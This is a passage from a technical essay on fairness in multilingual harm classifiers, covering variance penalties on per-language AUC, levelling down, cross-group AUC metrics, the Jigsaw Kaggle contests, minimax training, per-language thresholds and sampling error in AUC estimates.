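Perspective's AUCs in 12 languages show how easily this could happen. The deployed model averaged 0.919. If its AUCs in training had been the same and each language had supplied the same number of toxic comments, the multipliers for five of the languages would have been:

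| Language | AUC | λ = 2 | λ = 10 | λ = 31.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.977 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −2.7 |
| Dutch | 0.947 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Korean | 0.916 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Japanese | 0.896 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Indonesian | 0.819 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

At 31.6, Chinese and Hindi in Latin script would also have had negative multipliers.

The English ranking can still improve when its multiplier is negative, because the 12 multipliers always add up to 1, so a change that raises every language's AUC by 0.01 still raises the objective by 0.01. Training lowers English AUC only when it finds a change that affects English more than the other languages. A guard can easily learn such a change because it can tell which language a message is in. It could, for example, learn to add noise only to the scores of English messages.

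Suppose that four languages have an AUC of 0.68 and a fifth has 0.78, all with equal weights. The average is 0.70 and the variance is 0.0016, so at $\lambda=31.6$ the objective is 0.649. Lowering the fifth language to 0.68 raises the objective to 0.68, although no language has gained. Even an AUC of 0.66 in all five, which is worse for every language, gives a higher objective than the original.

A stratum with most of the data is partly protected from the penalty, because it pulls the average towards its own AUC. If English supplied 90% of the positives and its AUC was 0.1 higher than that of every other language, it would be only 0.01 above the average, and its multiplier at a penalty weight of 31.6 would be about 0.4. The penalty is more likely to push down the AUC of a small language that happens to do well.

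### Caps and one-sided penalties

The simplest repair is to cap $\lambda$. No multiplier is negative as long as $\lambda$ is at most $1/(2d)$, where *d* is the gap between the highest AUC and the average. This cap is about 8.6 for the Perspective figures and 3.3 for the first of the two imaginary combinations. The second combination becomes preferable at 1.9, so the penalty can favour the more even combination without rewarding a lower AUC for its own sake. The developer would have to update the cap during training because the gap changes.

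A fixed cap on $\lambda$ is also possible, but it may be too strict. If every AUC is between 0.5 and 1, none can be more than 0.5 above the average, so $\lambda=1$ is always safe. At $\lambda=1$, though, the first combination still scores higher than the second.

Investors face the same difficulty when they subtract a risk penalty from an expected return, because a portfolio can score lower after one of its possible outcomes improves. Han, Wang and Wu (2023), in *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures*, work out which combinations of average and spread avoid this.

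Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, use a combination of this kind to train classifiers. They penalise groups only for having a higher loss than average. Translated from losses to AUCs, one version of their objective is

$$\bar A-\kappa\sqrt{\sum_c w_c\,\max(0,\ \bar A-A_c)^2},\qquad 0\le\kappa\le1$$

If $\kappa$ is at most 1, raising a stratum's AUC never lowers this objective. On the Perspective figures at full strength, English would have a multiplier of 0.5 and Indonesian 3.6, so training would still concentrate on the weakest language. The objective also ranks the second imaginary combination higher once $\kappa$ exceeds 0.36. In the five-language example, it keeps the fifth language's AUC at 0.78.

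Without the square root, a penalty on only the squared shortfalls, with a weight of 31.6, would again give English a slightly negative multiplier. Counting only shortfalls doesn't protect the best-served group, because a higher AUC for that group raises the average and makes every shortfall larger.

Meisner and colleagues use a different safeguard. They choose $\lambda$ from a plot of every hospital's AUC, so a developer can see whether the spread is narrowing because the lowest AUCs are rising or because the highest are falling. In the kidney data, both happened. With six hospitals, a developer can easily spot and reject a value of $\lambda$ at which only the highest AUCs fall, but this is harder with 119 languages.

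### The debate over levelling down

Philosophers and lawyers use the term "levelling down" for a policy that reaches equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fair machine learning does this by default, because researchers measure fairness as the size of the gap between groups, which shrinks whether the worse-off group does better or the better-off group does worse.

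Suppose a system that predicts lung cancer misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its operator can catch more of these cases by treating borderline Black patients as high risk, but this also causes more false alarms. At some point, further changes would reduce accuracy too much. The remaining gap can then close only if the system misses more cancers among white patients, which helps no one.

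Mittelstadt and colleagues found the pattern in two widely used fairness toolkits. They ran Fairlearn's introductory example on census data, with somewhat larger decision trees, and used it to equalise the rates of positive decisions, true positives and true negatives between men and women, one at a time. Each time, the toolkit raised the rate for the group with the lower rate and lowered it for the other. IBM's AI Fairness 360 did the same on credit data. This happens because changing the least certain decisions in both groups reduces accuracy less than changing many decisions in one.

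These results are milder than pure levelling down, since one group did gain. But if a report gives only the gap, readers can't tell whether the lowest AUC rose or the highest fell. Publishing the AUC for each language, as Lees and colleagues did for Perspective, avoids that problem.

Mittelstadt and colleagues consider possible justifications for levelling down, such as using it to press for social change, and conclude that they rarely hold in practice. They prefer a minimum acceptable rate for every group. For a harm classifier, that could mean maximising adjusted AUC while keeping every language at or above 0.90. On the Perspective figures, only Japanese, Polish, Portuguese and Indonesian would then need extra weight, and the model would never be penalised for better ranking in English.

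The case against levelling down seems particularly strong for harm classifiers. If the English ranking gets worse, Indonesian users gain nothing, and English users get more wrongful blocks or more abuse. Levelling down also doesn't deter attackers who can choose their language, because the weakest language remains as weak as before.

### Penalties in large models

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested existing fairness methods on image classifiers. They used a large set of celebrity photographs, with men and women as the groups, and averaged the results over 13 labels, such as whether the person wears glasses. The methods narrowed the gaps between the groups, but every method lowered accuracy for both groups, including the worse-served one.

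Their explanation applies to any penalty that developers compute on training data. A large network can reach almost zero training error in every group, which leaves almost no gap to penalise. The gap on new data then comes almost entirely from differences in how well the network generalises to each group, which the penalty doesn't measure. Similarly, if a guard ranks every training pair correctly, its AUC is 1 in every language, and the variance penalty and its gradient are both zero. Its AUCs on new messages could still range from 0.82 to 0.98.

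Guards may not reach that point, since developers often fine-tune for only a few passes over the data and raters disagree about many labels. Zietlow and colleagues expect training-data penalties to work better where the labels are noisy. A developer could also compute the multipliers from held-out AUCs and apply them to the training pairs. That keeps the penalty active, but it can't help much once the model has learned all it can from its training pairs in the weak language.

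Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its accuracy on the worst-served group and collecting more data for that group. In place of new data, they generated synthetic images for whichever group had the worst results on held-out examples. When they trained on 160,000 photographs and defined four groups by sex and correct label, accuracy in the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. With only two groups and 10,000 photographs, both accuracies rose slightly. Perspective's results also became more even across languages without any penalty.

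### When a lower AUC might be worth accepting

The best defence of negative weights is that the best-served group's high AUC may come from a shortcut. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalise variance in loss across training populations, aiming for a model that works in populations absent from its training data. They accept that the penalty can raise the loss in the best-served population.

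One experiment illustrates the idea with handwritten digits, which a model must sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). The digits are red or green, and colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training populations, though more strongly in one than in the other. In the test population, the link between colour and label is reversed. Ordinary training produced a model with 87.4% accuracy on the training populations and 17.1% on the test population. With the variance penalty, accuracy was 71.5% in training and 68.7% in the test, because the model had stopped relying on colour.

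Some results in this comparison used settings tuned on the test population, which a developer couldn't do in practice. Krueger and colleagues also ran a standard suite of tests with settings chosen using only the training populations, and the advantage disappeared. The penalty was ahead by 0.5 points or less on three image datasets, including a version of the coloured digits, and behind by 0.8 points on a fourth.

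Harm classifiers learn shortcuts of this type, as Perspective did with the word "homosexual". That word is a useful clue in the comments that Borkan and colleagues released, but it would be a poor one on a forum for gay users. If a developer treated platforms as strata, the penalty might reduce the classifier's reliance on the word, while lowering AUC somewhat on platforms where the clue works. It is unclear whether the penalty would have this effect in a large guard, and the image results give little reason for confidence.

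Krueger and colleagues also show that the penalty can do harm, because it applies equally to a population that the model has learned badly and one whose labels are unpredictable. If raters in one language often disagree about what counts as abuse, no classifier can reach a high AUC there, and a strong penalty will lower the AUC for the other languages towards that level.

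## One threshold for all groups

The variance penalty acts only on the AUC within each stratum, but a platform that applies one threshold to everyone also needs scores to be comparable across languages. In the earlier example of seven Spanish and English messages, the ranking was perfect within each language, yet no single threshold worked for both.

### Two perfect rankings and no good threshold

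Suppose a classifier gives these scores to eight messages:

| Language | Harmless messages | Harmful messages |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.6 |
| B | 0.55, 0.65 | 0.8, 0.9 |

In each language, both harmful messages score above both harmless ones, so the within-language AUCs and the adjusted AUC are all 1 and the variance penalty is zero. Pooled AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81, because three of the 16 pairs are misordered. Each of the three combines a harmful message in language A with a harmless one in language B.

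| Threshold | Harmful messages missed in A | Harmless messages flagged in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 0.55 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 0.6 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.65 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.8 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Every threshold results in at least two errors. At these thresholds, all the misses occur among speakers of A and all the false alarms among speakers of B, and moving the threshold only changes which group is worse off.

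Adding the same number to every score in B leaves the order within B unchanged, so it doesn't change adjusted AUC. If we subtract 0.35 from the scores in B, pooled AUC rises to 1 and a threshold of 0.4 classifies every example correctly. If we add 0.1 instead, pooled AUC falls to 0.75. Adjusted AUC is 1 for the original scores and after either shift.

The gap can grow with the number of languages. If *K* languages are equally large, the classifier ranks perfectly within each, and no two languages' scores overlap, pooled AUC is $(K+1)/(2K)$. For 17 languages that is 0.53, barely better than chance.

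### How pooled AUC splits

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, write out the weighted average that makes up pooled AUC:

$$\text{AUC}=\sum_a\sum_b p_a^+\,p_b^-\,A_{ab}$$

Here $A_{ab}$ is the chance that a random harmful message from group *a* outscores a random harmless one from group *b*. Its weight is the product of *a*'s share of all harmful messages, $p_a^+$, and *b*'s share of all harmless ones, $p_b^-$. When *a* and *b* are the same group, $A_{ab}$ is a within-stratum AUC; otherwise it is a cross-stratum AUC. In the two-language example every weight is 1/4, so the overall AUC is the average of 1, 1, 1 and 1/4, which is 13/16.

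In a test set like PolyGuardPrompts, with 17 languages and the same number and mix of prompts in each, only one pair in 17 has both prompts in the same language. Adjusted AUC leaves out the other 94%.

Pooled AUC includes those pairs, but it is a poor way to detect shifted scores. Suppose that scores in language A are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around 0 for harmless messages and 2 for harmful ones. The distributions in language B are the same but one point higher. AUC within each language is 0.92. If the languages are equally large, pooled AUC is 0.90, so the shift lowers it by only about 0.02.

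The effect at a shared threshold is much larger. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless messages in A flags 9% in B, and it catches 37% of harmful messages in A and 75% in B. The two cross-language AUCs, 0.76 and 0.98, clearly show the shift.

### Cross-group AUC in risk scores

Kallus and Zhou call the cross-group figure xAUC, and the difference between its two directions the xAUC disparity. In the two-language example, the two xAUCs are 0.25 and 1. They calculated xAUC for models that predict reoffending, heart disease, creditworthiness and income. In the table, the first xAUC is for positives from the first group against negatives from the second, and the next is for the reverse.

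| Data | Groups | Within-group AUCs | Cross-group AUCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Black, white | 0.737, 0.701 | 0.604, 0.813 |
| Framingham | Men, women | 0.768, 0.768 | 0.795, 0.737 |
| German credit | Under 25, older | 0.726, 0.788 | 0.708, 0.802 |
| Adult income | Black, white | 0.923, 0.898 | 0.865, 0.944 |

The COMPAS data come from a dispute over a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported unequal error rates between Black and white defendants, and the tool's developer replied, in part, that AUC was similar within each group. Kallus and Zhou trained their own logistic regression on the data. The model rated a Black person who did not reoffend as safer than a white person who reoffended violently only 60% of the time. With the races reversed, the figure was 81%. Within-group AUC was slightly higher for Black people, so an auditor who looked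 only at that would have missed the problem, or even thought that white people were the ones disadvantaged.

The Framingham heart data are the closest real counterpart to the two-language example, because AUC is the same for men and women but the cross-group figures differ by 0.06.

Kallus and Zhou repeated the analysis with RankBoost, which trains on pairs, but this didn't help. The COMPAS figures were 0.599 and 0.827. Pooled AUC is an average, so a model can raise it without narrowing the gaps between the values it averages.

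With 17 languages there are 272 cross-language AUCs, too many to read one by one. Kallus and Zhou also define a version with two AUCs per group. One compares the group's positives with everyone's negatives, and the other compares the group's negatives with everyone's positives. That makes 34 AUCs in all.

### Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC

For toxicity classifiers, Borkan and colleagues had a similar idea. They divide comments into those that mention an identity, such as "gay" or "Muslim", and the background, which is all the rest. Three AUCs then describe each identity:

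- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the identity.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments from the background with harmless comments that mention the identity. A low value means that many harmless comments about the group score as high as real abuse.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background comments with toxic comments that mention the identity. A low value means that abuse involving the group tends to score too low.

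Borkan and colleagues tried these on simulated scores:

| Subgroup scores, compared with the background | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly higher | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Much higher | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Much lower | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Toxic and harmless poorly separated | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| More spread out, without overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| More spread out, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

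A large shift in a subgroup's scores affects only the two cross-group measures, and a small shift barely affects any of the measures. To detect small shifts, Borkan and colleagues add the average equality gap. For harmless comments, this is the probability that a comment from the subgroup scores higher than one from the background, minus 0.5. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and is 0.42 for the small shift in the first row. It does not detect a difference when the subgroup's scores are more spread out than the background's but centred on the same point.

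*Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) explains why one number per group wasn't enough. The team's earlier metric, pinned AUC, could hide some kinds of bias unless the mix of toxic and harmless comments was carefully controlled.

The three AUCs also helped to measure how well a fix to Perspective worked. Vasserman's *Conversation—AI* describes how Jigsaw added 4,620 comments, taken from Wikipedia articles and assumed to be harmless, to Perspective's training set of 127,820. Between the first version and the sixth, BPSN AUC on template sentences rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual", from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian".

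The shift had shrunk less than those figures suggest. The average equality gap for harmless sentences with "homosexual" fell from 0.50 to 0.45, so nearly all of them still scored higher than other harmless sentences, though most no longer scored higher than toxic sentences. Borkan and colleagues found improvement on real comments mainly in short ones, where the added data had been concentrated.

### The 2019 Jigsaw contest

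In 2019 Jigsaw ran a public contest based on these measures on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. The training data were the 1.8 million comments that Borkan and colleagues released. TensorFlow's *jigsaw unintended bias* lists two test sets of 97,320 comments each, one for the public ranking during the contest and one for the final ranking.

*Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias* (Vaidya, Mai and Ning, 2019) describes how the comments were labelled. Up to ten annotators rated each comment, and it counted as toxic if at least half of them called it toxic or very toxic. Annotators also marked which identities a comment mentions, but only for 405,130 of the comments. The contest used nine identities: male, female, homosexual, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Black, white, and psychiatric or mental illness. The number of comments mentioning each identity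 ranged from about 6,200 for mental illness to 64,500 for male.

For each of the three kinds of AUC, the organisers combined the nine identities with a power mean:

$$M=\Big(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{c=1}^{9}A_c^{-5}\Big)^{-1/5}$$

The negative exponent makes low values count for more. If eight identities have an AUC of 0.9 and one has 0.6, the ordinary average is 0.87 but the power mean is 0.81. The final score was

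$$\tfrac14\,\text{AUC}+\tfrac14\,M_{\text{subgroup}}+\tfrac14\,M_{\text{BPSN}}+\tfrac14\,M_{\text{BNSP}}$$

Half of the score therefore came from comparisons between comments that mention an identity and comments that don't. If we treat languages A and B as the identities, the classifier in the two-language example scores 0.60, despite its pooled AUC of 0.81 and adjusted AUC of 1.

More than 3,000 teams entered, and the top scores were close together. According to CLIST's *Standings Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* (2019), fourth place scored 0.947, 208th place 0.942 and 2,111th place 0.911. Packt's *Transformer-based solution* reports that a small version of the language model BERT scored 0.943 by itself, while a late entry that combined several larger models scored 0.947, which would have placed it in the top ten.

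The contest is the nearest thing to an open trial of training methods for AUC across groups, because entrants could use any loss and were scored only on ranking. Vasserman sums up the winners' methods as BERT models and "identity-aware data weighting". The third-place team blended BERT, GPT-2 and an older type of network. Its code notes, sakami0000's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, include coefficients for weighting the training examples but, like Vasserman's summary, omit the loss.

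In *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, which describes a competition solution in the top 5%, yurayli states that reducing bias required a custom loss or sample weights, and recommends training on soft labels with the logistic loss. A soft label is a fraction, such as the share of annotators who found a comment toxic. The logistic loss can use these fractions directly, while a standard pairwise loss needs every comment sorted into toxic or harmless first.

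Vaidya and colleagues, who used the contest's data and metrics, also trained a model with a weighted logistic loss. They gave harmless comments that mention an identity three times the usual weight, and trained the model to predict which identities a comment mentions as well as whether it is toxic. Compared with their best conventional model, this one raised pooled AUC only from 0.9697 to 0.9709, but it raised the power mean of subgroup AUCs from 0.9325 to 0.9407. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the weights.

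Reweighted logistic loss was therefore a documented and successful approach, and probably the winners' approach too, so doing well in a contest scored entirely by AUC didn't obviously require training on AUC. We don't know whether a pairwise loss would have done worse, because nobody compared the two on equal terms.

Weighting shifts an ideal classifier's scores in the same way as rebalancing the data. Tripling the weight of harmless messages in language B divides the odds of harm there by three, which changes the scores in the example as follows:

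| Message in B | Original score | Score after tripling the weight of harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Harmless | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Harmful | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Harmful | 0.90 | 0.75 |

With any threshold between 0.38 and 0.5, the classifier now makes no mistakes in either language. But the developer has to pick the right weight, and a weight of 20 would push harmful messages in B below the threshold for A.

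Newer results on this contest aren't always comparable with those from 2019. The scoring code in mlebench, a benchmark built from Kaggle contests, rounds each submitted score to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5 before computing AUC. In the original example, rounding would turn every score in B into 1, and AUC within B would drop from 1 to 0.5.

### The multilingual contest of 2020

Jigsaw's next contest tested toxicity classifiers in Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Turkish. Saifee's *Kaggle 3rd Place Solution* explains that entrants had no training data in three of the six languages and very little in the others. His team finished third with an AUC of 0.9523. They translated English comments into each language, labelled more text with their models' own predictions, and blended about 30 multilingual and single-language models.

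This contest used plain AUC, with no separate score for each language. If the six languages had been equally common, five sixths of the pairs that AUC compares would have contained comments in different languages. A team could then have gained points by shifting all of one language's scores up or down, without improving the ranking within any language. But a team could also have scored well overall while doing poorly in one language, if it did well in the other five. The power means used in 2019 made that harder.

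### Power means as a training objective

A developer could also train on a power mean, using smoothed AUCs. Differentiating the formula for *N* groups shows how much a small improvement in one group's AUC counts:

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial A_c}=\frac1N\Big(\frac{M}{A_c}\Big)^{6}$$

This is never negative, so a power mean, unlike the variance penalty, can't increase when the ranking in the best-served group gets worse. A group with an AUC of 0.55 gets $(0.85/0.55)^6$, or about 13.6, times the weight of a group at 0.85. The next table gives the weights for five equally important groups, relative to a plain average. The last column shows the weights for maximising only the lowest AUC, which is the limit of a power mean as its exponent goes to minus infinity.

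| AUC | Plain average | Power mean, exponent −5 | Lowest AUC only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 | 2.80 | 5 |
| 0.625 | 1 | 1.30 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 0.775 | 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0.21 | 0 |

These AUCs, spaced as before, are for the less even of Meisner and colleagues' two hypothetical marker combinations. Their power mean is 0.653. The more even combination has a lower average AUC but a power mean of 0.676, so it ranks higher under this objective too.

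An exponent of −5 is fairly mild when every AUC is high. On Perspective's figures for 12 languages, Indonesian (0.819) would get only 2.9 times the weight of English (0.977). With an exponent of −20, it would get about 41 times the weight. The developer has to choose the exponent, as with the variance penalty, but a bad choice does less damage than it would there.

A power mean of only the within-language AUCs would be 1 in the two-language example, whatever the exponent. The 2019 score accounts for the shift because it also includes BPSN and BNSP AUCs.

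### Minimax training on all kinds of pairs

Yang, Ko and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax AUC Fairness*, train on within-group and cross-group pairs together. With two groups there are four kinds of pairs, and their objective is to make the lowest of the four AUCs as high as possible:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{a,b}\ A_{ab}(\theta)$$

They argue that equal AUCs within groups and equal AUCs across groups aren't enough. Suppose a hiring model ranks a qualified woman above an unqualified woman 80% of the time but above an unqualified man only 60% of the time, and the same holds with the sexes reversed. Both comparisons between groups are balanced, yet qualified candidates fare worse against the other sex than against their own. This is possible but unusual. For example, it can't happen if all four sets of scores are normally distributed, because the gaps between the group averages don't allow it.

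Their algorithm replaces each AUC with a pairwise logistic loss and gives each kind of pair a weight:

1. Set each weight to that kind's share of all pairs.
2. Draw a batch that contains positives and negatives from both groups.
3. Calculate the average loss for each kind of pair, and move the model's parameters to reduce the weighted total.
4. Multiply each weight by $e^{\eta \times \text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
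5. Repeat from step 2, and stop when the highest of the four losses no longer falls on validation data.

Suppose pairs of a harmful message from A and a harmless one from B have a loss of 0.9, and the other three kinds of pair each have a loss of 0.2. With $\eta=1$, the weight on the badly ranked kind rises from 25% to 40% after one round and to 57% after two. Training then puts more emphasis on ranking those pairs correctly, and as their loss falls towards the others', the weights stop changing.

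Yang and colleagues tested this on data about income, bank marketing, reoffending and credit card defaults, using a small neural network and averaging the results over 25 runs. The table compares it with a method from *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* that penalises only the difference between the two cross-group AUCs. Evenness is the lowest of the four AUCs divided by the highest.

| Data | Pooled AUC, cross-group penalty | Pooled AUC, minimax | Evenness, cross-group penalty | Evenness, minimax |
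|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.894 | 0.901 | 0.950 | 0.953 |
| Bank marketing | 0.912 | 0.907 | 0.836 | 0.858 |
| Reoffending | 0.738 | 0.741 | 0.939 | 0.961 |
| Credit card default | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.952 | 0.968 |

Minimax training was more even on all four datasets and had a higher pooled AUC on three. Compared with ordinary AUC training, it kept over 99% of pooled AUC on the income and bank data and slightly improved it on the other two. Some of that improvement may come from longer training, since Yang and colleagues started minimax training from a model already trained for AUC. When they forced all four AUCs to be equal instead, the results were about as even but pooled AUC fell more.

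They also tested the objective with parts removed, using the income data. Training on only within-group pairs narrowed the gaps slightly. Training on only cross-group pairs nearly closed the cross-group gap but could leave the within-group gap in place. This supports training a harm classifier with one threshold on every kind of pair, although none of the four datasets contains text.

The method would be harder to use in many languages. With 17 languages, there are 289 ways to pair the language of a harmful message with that of a harmless one, and a batch with one harmful and one harmless message per language would estimate each loss from a single pair. Minimax training also puts its weight on whichever loss looks highest, so in a language with few labels it could fit random errors or mislabelled messages. Yang and colleagues guarantee convergence, but halving the permitted error multiplies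 the number of steps in their bound by 256. A power mean would be less sensitive to one bad estimate because it always gives the other groups some weight.

### Constraints on cross-group AUC

A developer could instead require the cross-group AUCs to be equal, or penalise the gap between them. With two languages this is easy, because adding a constant to one language's scores raises one cross-group AUC and lowers the other. With 17 languages there are 136 equalities to satisfy, and constants can't generally satisfy them all, so training would have to change the rankings themselves. As with any penalty on gaps, training could also satisfy the constraint by lowering the higher AUC instead of raising the lower one.

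Equal cross-group AUCs don't guarantee equal error rates at a given threshold either. Suppose harmless scores average 0 in both languages and harmful scores have the same higher average in both, but all scores in B are twice as spread out. The two cross-language AUCs are then equal, but a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless messages in A flags 6.1% of those in B.

A developer concerned about false alarms can target them more directly. TensorFlow's *Applying MinDiff to Improve Model Fairness* (2020) demonstrates this on a toxicity classifier whose false-positive rate differs for comments about different religions. It selects one set of harmless comments that mention Jews or Muslims and another that mention only Christians. The MinDiff training method then penalises differences between the scores of the two sets. Because the penalty uses only harmless comments, it doesn't push abuse of one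 group to score the same as abuse of another, and only the main loss addresses missed harm.

### Separate thresholds by language

The simplest remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group, which requires no retraining. In the two-language example, thresholds of 0.4 for A and 0.7 for B produce no errors. Developers who use OpenAI's moderation scores could already set thresholds this way.

Separate thresholds also show when adjusted AUC is the right thing to train for. Suppose a platform replaces each score with a percentile, the share of harmless messages in the same language that score lower. A threshold of 0.99 on this new scale flags 1% of harmless messages in every language. Percentiles of harmless messages are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in every language, so a harmful message's chance of outscoring a random harmless one is the same whichever language the harmless one is in. It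 follows that

$$A_{ab}=A_{aa}\ \text{ for every } b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{AUC}=\sum_a p_a^+A_{aa}$$

The right-hand side is adjusted AUC, so adjusted AUC equals the pooled AUC that a platform would get after setting thresholds to equalise false-positive rates across languages. The objection from shifted scores therefore applies fully to a platform that must use one threshold, but hardly at all to one that can set a threshold for each language.

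Kallus and Zhou tried a related correction, using a logistic curve to stretch or compress the disadvantaged group's risk scores without changing the order within the group. On the COMPAS data, the cross-group AUCs went from 0.604 and 0.813 to 0.724 and 0.716, while pooled AUC fell from 0.743 to 0.730. On the income data, pooled AUC fell by only 0.003. They present this to illustrate how much distortion equal cross-group AUCs would require, and doubt that such adjustments suit every use.

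Setting a threshold takes labelled data in each language. If half of the 39 Nyanja items in UbuntuGuard are harmless, a threshold set at the highest score among those 20 or so messages would have a false-positive rate of about 5% on average, so a developer can't use them to set a threshold with a 1% rate. A developer might use the threshold of a related language until more labelled data is available.

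The platform also needs to know each message's language. In the example, a message that scores 0.6 is harmful if it is in A and probably harmless if it is in B, so misidentifying the language can reverse the decision. Short messages, mixed languages and Hindi in Latin script make such mistakes more likely. Attackers could also add enough words from B to an abusive message in A to get the higher threshold. When the language is uncertain, the platform could average the message's percentiles across languages, weighted by the probability of each language, or send the message to a reviewer.

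Even when a message's language is certain, separate thresholds aren't always better. Suppose that 1% of messages in A and 10% in B are harmful, and that a message contains wording nine times as common in harmful messages as in harmless ones. The message has an 8% chance of being harmful if it is in A and a 50% chance if it is in B. If the scores are well calibrated in both languages, one threshold minimises the total loss from mistakes, and separate thresholds would block some messages that are less likely to be harmful than others that get through. But with one threshold, harmless messages in B would be wrongly flagged more often because of what other people write in B. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that treating a gap in xAUC as unfair assumes that innocent members of each group should face similar risks, however common offending is in their group.

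Separate thresholds are more contentious when groups are defined by an author's race or religion than when they are defined by language. A platform can identify the language from the message itself, but it would have to collect or guess the author's race or religion. Kallus and Zhou note that laws regulating disparate treatment, meaning different rules for different groups, usually require the same threshold for everyone.

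The ident labels in the 2019 contest avoid the privacy problem because they describe what a comment mentions, not who wrote it. Vaidya and colleagues filled in missing labels with a classifier that read the text, and a platform could do the same for live comments. But one comment can mention several identities, and nine identities give 512 possible combinations, most with too few comments to set a threshold. A higher threshold for every comment about gay people would also let through some abuse aimed at them. For groups like these, it is usually more practical to change the training data or the loss so that one threshold works, as Jigsaw did for Perspective.

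## What a difference in AUC between groups measures

Variance penalties, power means and per-language thresholds all respond to differences that a developer measures on a sample of messages. Part of any measured difference is due to chance. Another part may come from the test, if one language has harder messages, worse translations or more wrong labels than another. Training can reduce only the remaining part, and penalising differences caused by chance or the test can make the classifier worse.

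### Sampling error

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave radiologists a formula for the standard error of an estimated AUC. With a true AUC of *A*, $n_+$ harmful messages and $n_-$ harmless ones, it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+\,n_-}}$$

$Q_1$ is the chance that two random harmful messages both outscore one random harmless message, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random harmful message outscores two random harmless ones. Once *A* is fixed, both depend only slightly on how the scores are distributed, so Hanley and McNeil suggest the approximations $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$.

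If *A* is 0.90, $Q_1$ is 0.818 and $Q_2$ is 0.853. With 30 harmful and 300 harmless messages, the numerator is 0.090 + 0.237 + 12.747 = 13.074. Dividing by 9,000 gives 0.00145, and the square root is 0.038. An estimate from this sample could easily be from 0.83 to 0.97.

| Harmful messages | Harmless messages | Standard error at a true AUC of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.151 |
| 30 | 300 | 0.038 |
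| 30 | 3,000 | 0.038 |
| 300 | 300 | 0.013 |

Nearly all of the error comes from having too few harmful messages. Ten times as many would cut the error by two thirds, while the same increase in harmless messages would barely change it.

Suppose a classifier has a true AUC of 0.90 in each of 17 languages, and its developer tests it on 30 harmful and 300 harmless messages per language. Sampling error alone will make the best and worst estimates differ by about 0.14 on average. The standard deviation of the 17 estimates will be about 0.038, nearly as large as the 0.043 that Lees and colleagues found across 12 languages for the deployed Perspective model. The spread in Perspective's results mostly reflects real differences between languages, because each estimate comes from roughly 100,000 comments.

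Hanley and McNeil calculate that a study needs 176 positives and 176 negatives for each curve to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUCs of 0.825 and 0.900. Swahili is the only one of the ten languages in UbuntuGuard with that many test items.

### Correcting the spread

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that chance inflates every common summary of the differences between groups. For the variance, they work out by how much. With *K* groups and a standard error of $\sigma_c$ in group *c*,

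$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed variance}]=\text{true variance}+\frac1K\sum_c\sigma_c^2$$

They therefore subtract the average sampling variance from the observed variance, and report zero if the result is negative. Their examples use accuracy and error rates, but the formula holds for AUC too if each group has its own independent sample.

Suppose five languages, each with 30 harmful and 300 harmless messages, have estimated AUCs of 0.84, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.96. The observed variance is 0.0020, and the average sampling variance is about 0.0014. Subtracting the sampling variance leaves 0.0006, which reduces the standard deviation from 0.045 to 0.024, so about half of the apparent spread was noise.

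In one simulation, Lum and colleagues divided 5,000 people into 100 equal groups and gave the model an accuracy of exactly 80% in each. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.057 between the groups' measured accuracies. They also estimated uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data. In 1,000 runs, the bootstrap intervals for the uncorrected variance between groups never included the true value of zero. Correcting only for the noise in the original sample didn't help, because resampling adds more noise. After they corrected for both, 99.7% of the intervals included zero.

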